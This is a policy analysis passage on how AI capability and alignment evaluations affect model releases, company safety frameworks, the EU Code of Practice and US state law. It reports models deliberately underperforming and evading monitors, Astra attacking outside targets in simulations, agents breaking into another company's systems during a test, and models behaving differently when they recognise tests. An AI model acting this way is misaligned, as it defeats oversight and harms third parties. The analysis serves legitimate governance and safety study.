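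### From a cyber test to a delayed release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through this whole process in the summer of 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs safeguards before release, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. In cyber security, Critical means a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal.

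OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the flaws had appeared in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this version than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser to run commands on the underlying computer, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

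ExploitBench probably contributed least to the finding. It mainly tests known flaws, while the threshold concerns unknown ones. A perfect score also shows that the test has become too easy. The experts' exercise was slower and harder to repeat, but it tested almost exactly what the threshold describes.

On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might be Critical and began requiring monitoring whenever anyone at the company ran it with tools. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, and two days later it released the model, at first limiting the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers.

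OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the early results on Astra and a break-in earlier that summer as reasons for slowing down. In the break-in, OpenAI agents taking another cyber test got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in one stage of training on its newest models mainly to the break-in. The wider monitoring is easier to credit to the evaluation, because OpenAI gives the finding of 7 August as the reason for it.

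### What triggers a safeguard, and who decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026 version) follow the same general plan as OpenAI's framework, but they differ in which dangers they cover and who makes the final decision.

| Developer | Findings that count | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model is High or Critical in biology and chemistry, cyber security or AI self-improvement | Safeguards before release at High, and also during development at Critical | A group of internal safety leaders recommends; the company's leadership decides |
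| Anthropic | The model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, commit sabotage with catastrophic results, or automate AI research | Filters, vetted access and tighter security for weapons; monitoring and published risk reports for the rest | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a set level in weapons, cyber security, manipulation, AI research or evading oversight | Safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, plus a written safety case at the higher levels | An "appropriate governance function", which the company does not identify |

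None of the three companies names a test and a score that would automatically trigger a safeguard. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn when a model may be nearing a critical level, but its framework contains no figures for them. Google DeepMind may move an alert threshold if a model reaches it but the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level.

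Leaving the tests unnamed is defensible, as it is in a statute, because a framework that named ExploitBench would have become useless once Astra scored 100 per cent. But a company that hasn't said which tests count can decide after it sees the results, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

Frameworks can also be vague about what a developer will do after an evaluation finding. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical finding, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the revision. Sixteen months later, it was working out many of the details when it already had a model that might be Critical.

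According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this commitment with two lists: what it plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what the whole industry ought to do, which Anthropic does not promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. That may be true, but the change makes the promise to stop depend on what competitors are doing. For example, Anthropic still commits to delay development and release as needed if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

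### xAI's numerical threshold for honesty

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did name a test and a score. In the *Risk Management Framework* it published in August 2025, it made deployment conditional on a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, the honesty benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it believes. This gives MASK one of the clearest routes from a research paper into a company's rules. Anyone who can run the benchmark can check whether a model passes.

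However, the threshold is so lenient that a model could answer dishonestly in 49 per cent of the test cases and still qualify. xAI's model cards reported rates of 43 per cent for Grok 4 and 49 per cent for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1, so both passed, even though the newer model did worse. The newer model's true rate could easily be above the limit, since a measured rate of 49 per cent on 1,000 independent prompts has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

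It is also unclear what the rate measures. Smith and colleagues showed, with the example of the secret service agent who reassures the President, that MASK can mark a model as dishonest when it is writing fiction. They point out that MASK's creators presented it as a measure of a model's overall tendency to lie, not necessarily as a source of labels for individual transcripts. xAI uses it roughly as an overall measure. But the overall rate is an average of the individual labels, and averaging removes random errors but not errors that lean in the same direction.

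Counting role-play as lying makes a model look worse than it is, but the error is not a safe one, because a developer could lower the measured rate of lying by training its model to step out of character when a prompt looks artificial. The score would improve, but the model might be just as likely to mislead a real customer. Smith and colleagues also warn that a deception test designed around one model may not work on another that responds differently, which makes a fixed limit for every future model harder to defend.

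A lower limit would not solve this. If xAI cut it to 10 per cent, the rule would allow fewer failures on MASK, but nobody would know how much less deception it allowed. xAI could learn more by having people label a sample of the failures as lies or fiction, then setting the limit on the lies alone.

### Acting because a test could not rule out the danger

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with "AI Safety Level 3" protections. The company had concluded that it could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological or chemical weapon. It had ruled this out for every earlier model, but it had not established that Claude Opus 4 could give such help.

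The protections included classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations and block dangerous help, and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic also counts as protections vetted exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties, and continual attempts to break the safeguards. Most customers never ask about weapons, so the burden on them is small. Under the break-even rule, a small burden and an enormous possible loss justify acting even when the probability of that loss is very low.

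Anthropic still had some control over how demanding the standard would be. Eight days before the launch, it amended the security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders, such as employees with privileged access. The standard had previously excluded only insiders controlled by a highly sophisticated state. Anthropic published the change and may have had good technical reasons for it, but the standard was a weaker commitment than it appeared because the company could narrow it just before it applied.

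*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a later and much better test of the underlying worry. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. In summer 2025, the novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

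This result is evidence that the models of the time did not turn many novices into competent virologists. Because models had done very well on written biology tests, it also suggests that such tests overstate what a beginner can do in a laboratory with a model's help. Anyone who estimated a high probability of harm in May 2025 because of those scores should have lowered their estimate.

AI may still have made a difference in the trial. So few people finished that the group with AI would have needed about 14 completions, nearly three times as many as the other group, for the difference to be statistically significant. The people with AI also succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. Because that range includes more than doubling a novice's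 chances, a developer can't use the result to rule out a serious risk.

The trial also doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to act. The company had to decide before the trial began, and a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small. The trial tested only one route to harm, with inexperienced people and models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much a later model would help a biology graduate or a group whose members have different skills.

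There is no clear way for the trial to lead Anthropic to relax the protections. The company's current policy is to keep them at least as strong as they are now. Uncertainty was enough for Anthropic to introduce them, but it has not stated any result that would lead it to remove them. This is reasonable while models keep improving, because a reassuring result about an old model soon stops applying. But it gives researchers less reason to run expensive trials, since finding no effect is unlikely to change anything.

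OpenAI has taken the same precautionary approach more broadly. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber ability. By July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied the High label in both cyber security and biology to all three models in a new family, including the cheapest. Once a company treats every new model as High, the evaluation for High has little effect on release decisions, and only the test for Critical can still change its plans.

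### Mythos and a restriction that no threshold required

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find severe flaws in every major browser and operating system. Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to selected companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

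Anthropic's decision to give most customers no access to the model was a bigger change of plan than the biology safeguards, but it is hard to trace to the company's framework. The July 2026 version of the framework has thresholds for weapons, sabotage and automated research but none for cyber attacks, and Anthropic did not list the removal of one among the changes it logged between February and May. Google DeepMind and OpenAI do have cyber thresholds. When Astra crossed OpenAI's, OpenAI restricted it less than Anthropic restricted its own model.

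The cost of running Mythos could also explain the restriction, but OpenAI's later handling of Astra makes this a little less likely. OpenAI found similar abilities in Astra and also restricted advanced cyber work to selected users, although it released the rest of the model widely. These are only two cases, however, and OpenAI already knew about Glasswing and may have followed its example.

The finding was unusually easy to act on because the browser's own engineers could confirm whether a flaw existed. Nobody had to argue about what the model believed or whether it was playing a role. The finding also implied a next step, giving defenders a head start. Nearly all of Weiss's conditions for research to settle a decision were met.

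Anthropic kept its discretion throughout, including over which organisations got access. Because its framework has no cyber threshold, it has no rule about what evidence would justify releasing a similar model more widely. A less cautious developer with the same finding could have released its model immediately without breaking any commitment of this kind.

### White-box findings in system cards

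Evidence from models' internal activity has appeared in system cards since 2025, but it has influenced releases much less than these cyber and biology tests. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging such evidence by the actions it leads to. An action counts only if people would not have taken it without the insight and it serves a purpose beyond understanding models. They consider Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude's internal activity one of the relatively few cases where researchers demonstrated a practical use.

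Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, describes an early attempt to use evidence from inside a model before a release. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising the tests. Researchers found patterns of internal activity linked to recognising artificial situations, suppressed them, and reran some of the tests. The model behaved somewhat worse in some of them, but Anthropic judged that it still compared well with earlier models and released it. The experiment made the behavioural scores more informative by testing one way they could be misleading.

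Anthropic used a white-box method while training Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, a set of third-party notes on the system card, describes an automated process that periodically sampled training transcripts and looked for internal features linked to deception, distress, awareness of being tested, and exploiting flaws in the scoring. This could help a developer find and repair a faulty training exercise months before a release decision. But Anthropic restricted Mythos because the model's behaviour showed what it could do to other people's software.

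White-box methods have had a more direct effect as safeguards. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity for signs of cyber abuse. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the classifiers can pause an answer partway through, and a separate check then determines whether it continues. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a January 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, reported that the company was using probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini.

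These probes are used to detect misuse, which a reviewer can label without knowing what the model believes. Developers can therefore measure the probes' errors against these labels and reset their thresholds when users change their behaviour. This is probably why misuse detection was the first use of probes that companies put into their products.

OpenAI's internal monitoring comes closer to detecting a model's own misconduct. OpenAI runs classifiers on the model's internal activity at every token the model produces, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that monitoring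 uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

This meets the standard of Orgad and colleagues, at least in design, because a signal from inside the model can start a process that ends with people stopping the model. The classifiers also don't have to avoid every false alarm, since one at the first stage uses only some computing time. OpenAI's announcement doesn't report the classifiers' recall or false positive rate. Without the recall, nobody outside the company can tell how much misconduct never reaches the investigators.

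The release of Astra shows how much a white-box method could matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers told the models to reason in unusual ways, such as alternating upper-case and lower-case letters or thinking about something unrelated to the question. When the reasoning was around 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. A model that can control its reasoning on instruction may also be able to keep incriminating thoughts out of it. When instructed to do so, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without alerting monitors built to detect this.

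OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was better behaved than Sol and so monitors would have less misconduct to catch. In a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times. But the monitor judged the models' reasoning, which had become less reliable as evidence, so some of the drop could be misconduct that it missed. The size of the drop and Astra's better results on tests that inspect actions directly suggest that much of the improvement is real, though OpenAI can't tell from the flags how much.

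In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra never attacked a decoy system it had no permission to touch, while Sol did so in more than half of the runs. But outside testers gave OpenAI further reasons for caution. Britain's AI Security Institute ran a different simulation, in which Astra was given a hard cyber exercise and seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in two of 500 when the instructions explicitly prohibited internet use. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, partly because the model often recognised that it was being tested.

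To its credit, OpenAI published all of these results, but none of them prevented the release. It did extend its misconduct monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, at considerable cost. It says it is also investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring, in case written reasoning becomes even less informative. It promises not to accept a decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it hasn't published the limit. If it did, and chose a test in advance to check whether a model had passed it, the results of a white-box method could one day determine whether OpenAI releases a model.

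### Where companies keep their discretion

The evaluations that changed releases measured what a model could do, and companies could respond to the results without giving up the product. Anthropic added filters to Opus 4 and chose who could use Mythos, while OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks and restricted part of it. The honesty and white-box tests examined what a model tends to do or may be hiding. Their results changed how companies monitored or described their models, but no company cancelled a release because of them. The two kinds of results had different effects partly because the quality of the evidence differed, and partly because companies can block questions about viruses but have no filter that removes a hidden goal.

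One company can respond differently to similar doubts about its models. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. In 2025, similar doubt about biology had led the company to apply the full protections. This time it kept to its finding and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. The report covered some of what Anthropic would have had to address if the model had crossed the threshold. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the policy that set the threshold.

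All three companies may also take their rivals into account. OpenAI can adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do, and Anthropic allows a similar argument but requires approval from its board and the trust that helps govern the company. The break-even formula supports this reasoning up to a point. If an attacker can get the same help elsewhere, a safeguard prevents less of the loss, so *s* falls and the case for the safeguard weakens. But each company could cite the others as a reason to relax its safeguards, and all of them could end up with weaker safeguards even though nobody has shown that the risk is small.

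The argument also fails for misaligned models, because a rival's careless release does not reduce the damage a company's own model might do. In its framework, Google DeepMind considers other companies' models when judging safeguards against misuse, but not when judging safeguards against a model acting on its own.

Outside checks on these judgements are still limited. Anthropic requires itself to get an external review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves important information out of its public version. About once a year, it will also commission a separate review of whether it followed its procedures, but that review won't assess whether it judged the risks correctly.

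## Writing evaluation quality into law

A developer that writes its own safety framework chooses its tests and also judges whether they were good enough. European law has begun to take that judgement away from the developer. Article 55 of the AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluations, and a Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out what a sound evaluation requires. Part of the Code closely resembles a working paper from eight months earlier, so one idea can be traced most of the way from research into law.

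### From a working paper to the Code

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the Code and published their first draft on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The draft required companies to run evaluations "with high scientific rigour" but did not define the phrase. Below the requirement, the drafters asked readers how to put scientific rigour into practice and when companies should be free to depart from it.

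Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) offered an answer the same month in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*. The four authors, three of whom worked at RAND, an American research organisation, named the chairs of the Code's working groups among their main intended readers. They pointed out that European law was about to depend on evaluations of general-purpose AI, but no standards existed for them. One science test, for example, had given noisy results over ten runs. Meta had tested Llama 3's safety by checking whether it complied with harmful requests, but had not accounted for how cheaply users could remove its safeguards. The authors called for evaluations to have internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. An evaluation is portable if different organisations can easily run it on their own equipment.

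All four appeared in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of 19 December 2024, about five weeks after the first draft. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, kept three of them.

| Quality | Paskov and colleagues, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final Code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results "represent the truth in the evaluation setting" | The same words | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting" |
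| External validity | Results can be a proxy for behaviour "in contexts outside of the evaluation environment" | The same words | Results are "suitably calibrated" to be such a proxy |
| Reproducibility | The same data, methods, code and conditions give consistent results | Almost the same words | Almost the same words |
| Portability | A range of stakeholders can "consistently and seamlessly implement and assess" evaluations | The same words, for "other researchers and engineers" | Absent |

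The term "portability" is the best evidence that the drafters borrowed from the paper. Two groups could have independently chosen internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, since the first two are standard terms in the social sciences and Paskov and colleagues cite an older source for their definition of the third. But it is very unlikely that both groups independently added portability and defined it in the same words. Both texts also recommend running evaluations in a "privacy-preserving manner" and illustrate this with almost the same example. Their suggestions for showing internal validity start in the same order, from sample sizes and random seeds to evidence that test questions did not leak into the training data.

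It is less certain how the text reached the drafters. They said they made most changes to this part of the Code in response to requests to clarify terms such as "scientific rigour", and they named no paper. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of one of the working groups, had written a 2023 paper with two of Paskov's co-authors, Everett Smith and Lisa Soder. The drafters could therefore have got the wording from a conversation or a comment on the first draft as easily as from the published paper.

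The wording probably came from Paskov and colleagues, but the demand for rigour was already in the first draft. Without the paper, the drafters would still have had to define rigour, and would probably have settled on internal and external validity. They probably wouldn't have thought of portability, the one quality the final Code dropped. A trace of portability remains, since a company can show that an evaluation is reproducible by using publicly available tools and technical standards.

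The second draft also proposed numerical targets, and none of them survived:

- 75 per cent of the evaluations that a company relies on should have high internal and external validity;
- other people should have reproduced 50 per cent of those for the highest level of risk;
- 25 per cent should be fully portable, with no target for small companies;
- all of them should report their uncertainty.

The first target would have been hard to apply, because the draft gave no way to decide whether validity was "high". The second was much clearer and would have been demanding, because many published results omit the settings another team would need to reproduce them. The final Code requires evaluations to be reproducible but does not require anyone to have reproduced them.

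The paper's main proposal was a taskforce of vetted, independent researchers who would update the standards regularly, perhaps every twelve months, approve outside evaluators, and audit evaluations. The Code creates no such body. Paskov and colleagues had warned that standards could do harm if nobody adapted them as the science changed, and the Code relies on flexible wording to address this.

### What the Code requires of an evaluation

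Most of the requirements are in Appendix 3. They apply to the full risk assessment a company makes before it puts a model on the European market. The quicker tests it runs during development don't have to meet them.

Samwald and colleagues list many ways to show internal validity, including large enough samples, tests of statistical significance, repeated runs under different conditions, close reading of transcripts, and reports of agreement between human annotators. These cover much of what a careful validation would include. However, the items are only examples, so a company can leave any of them out and argue that it has shown validity in another way. The Code also doesn't require a detector's recall or false positive rate, or a comparison with a cheaper method. A company could report only a high AUROC for its deception probe and arguably satisfy the wording.

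The AI Office gets some data for checking a company's claims, because each company must send it a report on the model with at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. A sample of five can easily miss labelling errors. If 20 per cent of an evaluation's transcripts have the wrong label, there is a one-in-three chance that none of them will be in the sample (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If 5 per cent are wrong, the chance is about three in four. The Office can ask for a larger sample, and an official who wants to check the labels should always request one.

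**Elicitation.** Evaluators must bring out a model's full abilities with techniques that are at least state of the art. They must match what a relevant attacker could do, so if attackers could retrain a model to remove its safeguards, evaluators must try this too. This would fix the fault that Paskov and colleagues found in Meta's tests. Evaluators must also test the model with tools and software that match those customers are expected to use with it.

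The same techniques must minimise the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by deliberately underperforming. This seems to call for work like Anthropic's attempt to suppress test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the company has to minimise the risk only as far as current techniques allow, and doesn't have to prove that the model was honest.

The Code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour that serves a goal of evading oversight. The definition doesn't require the model to know that what it says is false or to intend anyone to believe it. This makes deception easier to label, because an evaluator can check what people came to believe without establishing what the model believed. The definition also covers more than strategic deception. A model can also deceive people with carefully selected true statements,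 which a probe for knowing falsehoods isn't designed to detect. A company that uses such a probe to meet the Code therefore has to explain how the company covers the other cases.

The Code requires evaluation teams to have adequate access to the model, including to its activations "as appropriate". The second draft had asked companies only to work towards giving more evaluators this kind of access. The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, which makes the phrase less of an escape clause than it sounds. Evaluators who want activations therefore have to argue that they can't do the job properly without them. That argument is not yet easy to make, because probes have had mixed results in detecting hidden goals.

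Teams must also have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug and run them, and analyse the results. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most risks and methods. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. That doesn't prove a breach, because the 20 days are only an example and OpenAI had other outside testers. But three days would be hard to defend if OpenAI relied on Apollo's work to meet the requirement for outside evaluation.

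A company must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate its model unless one of two exemptions applies. One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the Code appeared. To qualify, the company must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and know of no differences that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.

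This exemption makes sense for dangerous abilities, since a model that is worse at biology than its predecessor is unlikely to be more useful to someone making a weapon. It is much riskier for deception, because a model can be both less capable and less honest than its predecessor. The company has to consider known differences in the model's tendencies, but that doesn't cover a hidden goal nobody has found yet, and outside evaluators are among the people most likely to look for one.

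The second exemption applies if a company starts an adequate search early, such as a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. A company that uses this exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exemption partly answers opponents of a firm requirement, who had argued that there were too few expert assessors. But a company could also get no applicants because it offered poor terms.

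### How a new method qualifies

The Code relies on two terms whose content changes as research advances, and it names no specific test. "Best practice" means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available at a given time. "State of the art" means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Companies have to run evaluations that are at least state of the art. A new method can therefore count as state of the art as soon as researchers have shown that it is better, without anyone amending the Code and before any company has adopted it. In principle, a company can't defend an outdated test on the grounds that its competitors use it too.

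The second draft instead counted a method as state of the art if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators available. It also excluded benchmarks that had become too easy and any methods that the AI Office listed as insufficiently rigorous. Nobody had a procedure for finding out what most AI safety researchers thought, so the final definition is probably easier to use. But it is vaguer, and without the list, companies have less warning of what the Office will reject.

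The provider decides first whether a method qualifies. It must record why it chose a practice and show this record to the AI Office on request. The Office can disagree, and if the dispute ends in a fine, the EU's courts can review the decision. No scientific body certifies a method at any stage. Researchers who want companies to adopt a method therefore have to convince the companies or the Office. A paper that compares the new method with the one companies already use will help more than a paper that reports only the new method's accuracy.

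The Code requires evaluations to be both advanced and rigorous, but the newest methods are usually the least tested. For example, the October 2026 probes in *Telling FIBS* are probably among the most advanced methods, but at a low false positive rate they missed most of the lies about hidden goals. A company could reasonably decline to rely on them. It would have more trouble explaining why it hadn't checked for such lies at all, since asking the model directly takes very little effort.

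New research can also affect models that are already on sale. A company must update its report to the AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include a material improvement in evaluation methods and developments that undermine the external validity of tests the company has already run. If researchers find a serious flaw in a popular test, several companies could therefore have to reopen their assessments without the AI Office acting first. But each company decides for itself whether the flaw is serious enough, which weakens the requirement.

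### From a weak evaluation to a fine

Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 55 binds all five companies, and signing does not conclusively prove compliance. The legal duties apply from 2 August 2025 and the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

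A case about a poor evaluation could go through five steps:

1. The AI Office asks the company for documents. It can also open a "structured dialogue" about the company's internal tests and safeguards.
2. If the documents are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a large-scale risk, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* gives the legal text.
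3. The Commission issues a decision that demands access to the model and sets a deadline.
4. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.
5. The Commission can fine the company, after sending it preliminary findings and giving it at least 21 days to reply.

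Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's trade press article *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The 3 per cent figure sets the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The second step can begin with the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The Panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a model it suspects of posing an EU-wide risk. Article 92 specifically mentions such an alert as a reason to evaluate a model, though the Office doesn't have to act on it. The Panel also helps to develop evaluation tools and methods, which makes it the nearest thing in the Act to the taskforce that Paskov and colleagues wanted. They suggested the Panel as one of two bodies that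 could host the taskforce. Researchers with a well-validated method and a worrying result have good reason to show both to the Panel's members.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) now sets detailed rules for the third step. It came into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. This would almost certainly let it run a probe on a proprietary model, which outside researchers can't currently do without the developer's consent.

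The Commission can also require a company to switch off any logging that would record the Commission's tests. Otherwise, the company could see the questions and train its next model to answer them well, which would make the tests much less informative.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, but finding them could be difficult. In judging their independence, it has to consider any contracts they have had with the company, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. Many of the people with the most experience testing unreleased models gained it while working for developers. A contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, and members of the Scientific Panel can take on the work directly. Still, an evaluation company that depends on developers for its income may have to choose between working for them and working for the Commission.

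In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it has opened formal proceedings. It needs grounds for urgency, such as a risk of serious damage to health, and a *prima facie* (first-examination) finding that the company has broken the law. Because the measure is meant to be temporary, this lower standard of proof fits the principle that reversible measures need less evidence. But a few weeks off the market can be very expensive for a company whose models become outdated within months.

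There is no public sign that the Commission has used any of these powers against a model, but it has had them for only four months and could be evaluating one confidentially. The first cases will probably concern missing documents or refused access, because those breaches are easy to prove. To punish a company for evaluating its model badly, the Commission would have to show that a better method existed and that the company should have used it. Its main evidence would be published validation studies, and there are still very few it could cite on testing models for deception.

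### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its strictest requirements on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they test their models for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

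SB 53 sets no standard for how good the tests have to be. A developer can use a weak benchmark as long as it describes the benchmark truthfully and follows its own framework. If it misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with billions in revenue, that is small compared with the EU's maximum. The law's main effect is probably to make evaluations visible enough for outsiders to criticise them.

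California law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These include a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it, so developers can test aggressively without reporting every case they provoke, but they must report the same behaviour if it appears in ordinary use.

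This makes detectors that run on real activity legally important. A developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents, and so have more to report, than one that doesn't. SB 53 does not require any particular level of monitoring, so it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents, much as liability can discourage them from writing dangers down.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have required large developers to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing with legislators to amend it so that it largely followed California's law, which has no such requirement. The amended version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both states also face federal opposition. In December 2025,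 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

### Many provisions, few duties

Paskov and colleagues hoped that European standards would spread, either because other governments copied them or because companies applied them everywhere. So far, few governments have copied them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules in 20 places that have a stake in how AI is used but host none of the most advanced developers. The 20 include the EU but not the United States or China. The working paper covers rules on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting some uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents.

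Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the four areas, so governments are clearly paying attention to the subject. Eleven have provisions in all four, but only five have more than one in each. Only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the 20 legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost all the evaluation bodies that the study found have no power to act on their results.

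These counts treat a vague sentence in a national strategy and a detailed legal duty as one provision each, so they don't measure how strict any country is. The finding about binding duties is more informative because it doesn't depend on the counts. A researcher outside Europe and the United States who wants a method to become law will find few statutes to attach it to, although Schwab and colleagues report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for providers in the sample.

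Companies may still extend the effects of the European rules beyond Europe themselves. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about this. One side argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe, so customers elsewhere gain little. The other replies that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. For evaluations, the second argument is stronger. A company that runs a rigorous test because of European law learns something about a model it sells worldwide, and any flaw it fixes is fixed for everyone. The public may not see the full results, however, because the company must send its full report only to the AI Office and can publish a summary with sensitive details removed.

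Enforcement matters to both arguments. Anton Leicht, a critic whom Schwab and colleagues discuss, considers European enforcement against the leading developers politically fragile, because those developers are mostly American and the US government treats control over its AI industry as a strategic necessity. If he is right, the Commission may hesitate to withdraw an American model even with good evidence. It could more easily demand access to the model and run its own tests, which would at least show whether the company's evaluation was sound.

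## Government testing by agreement in the United States and Britain

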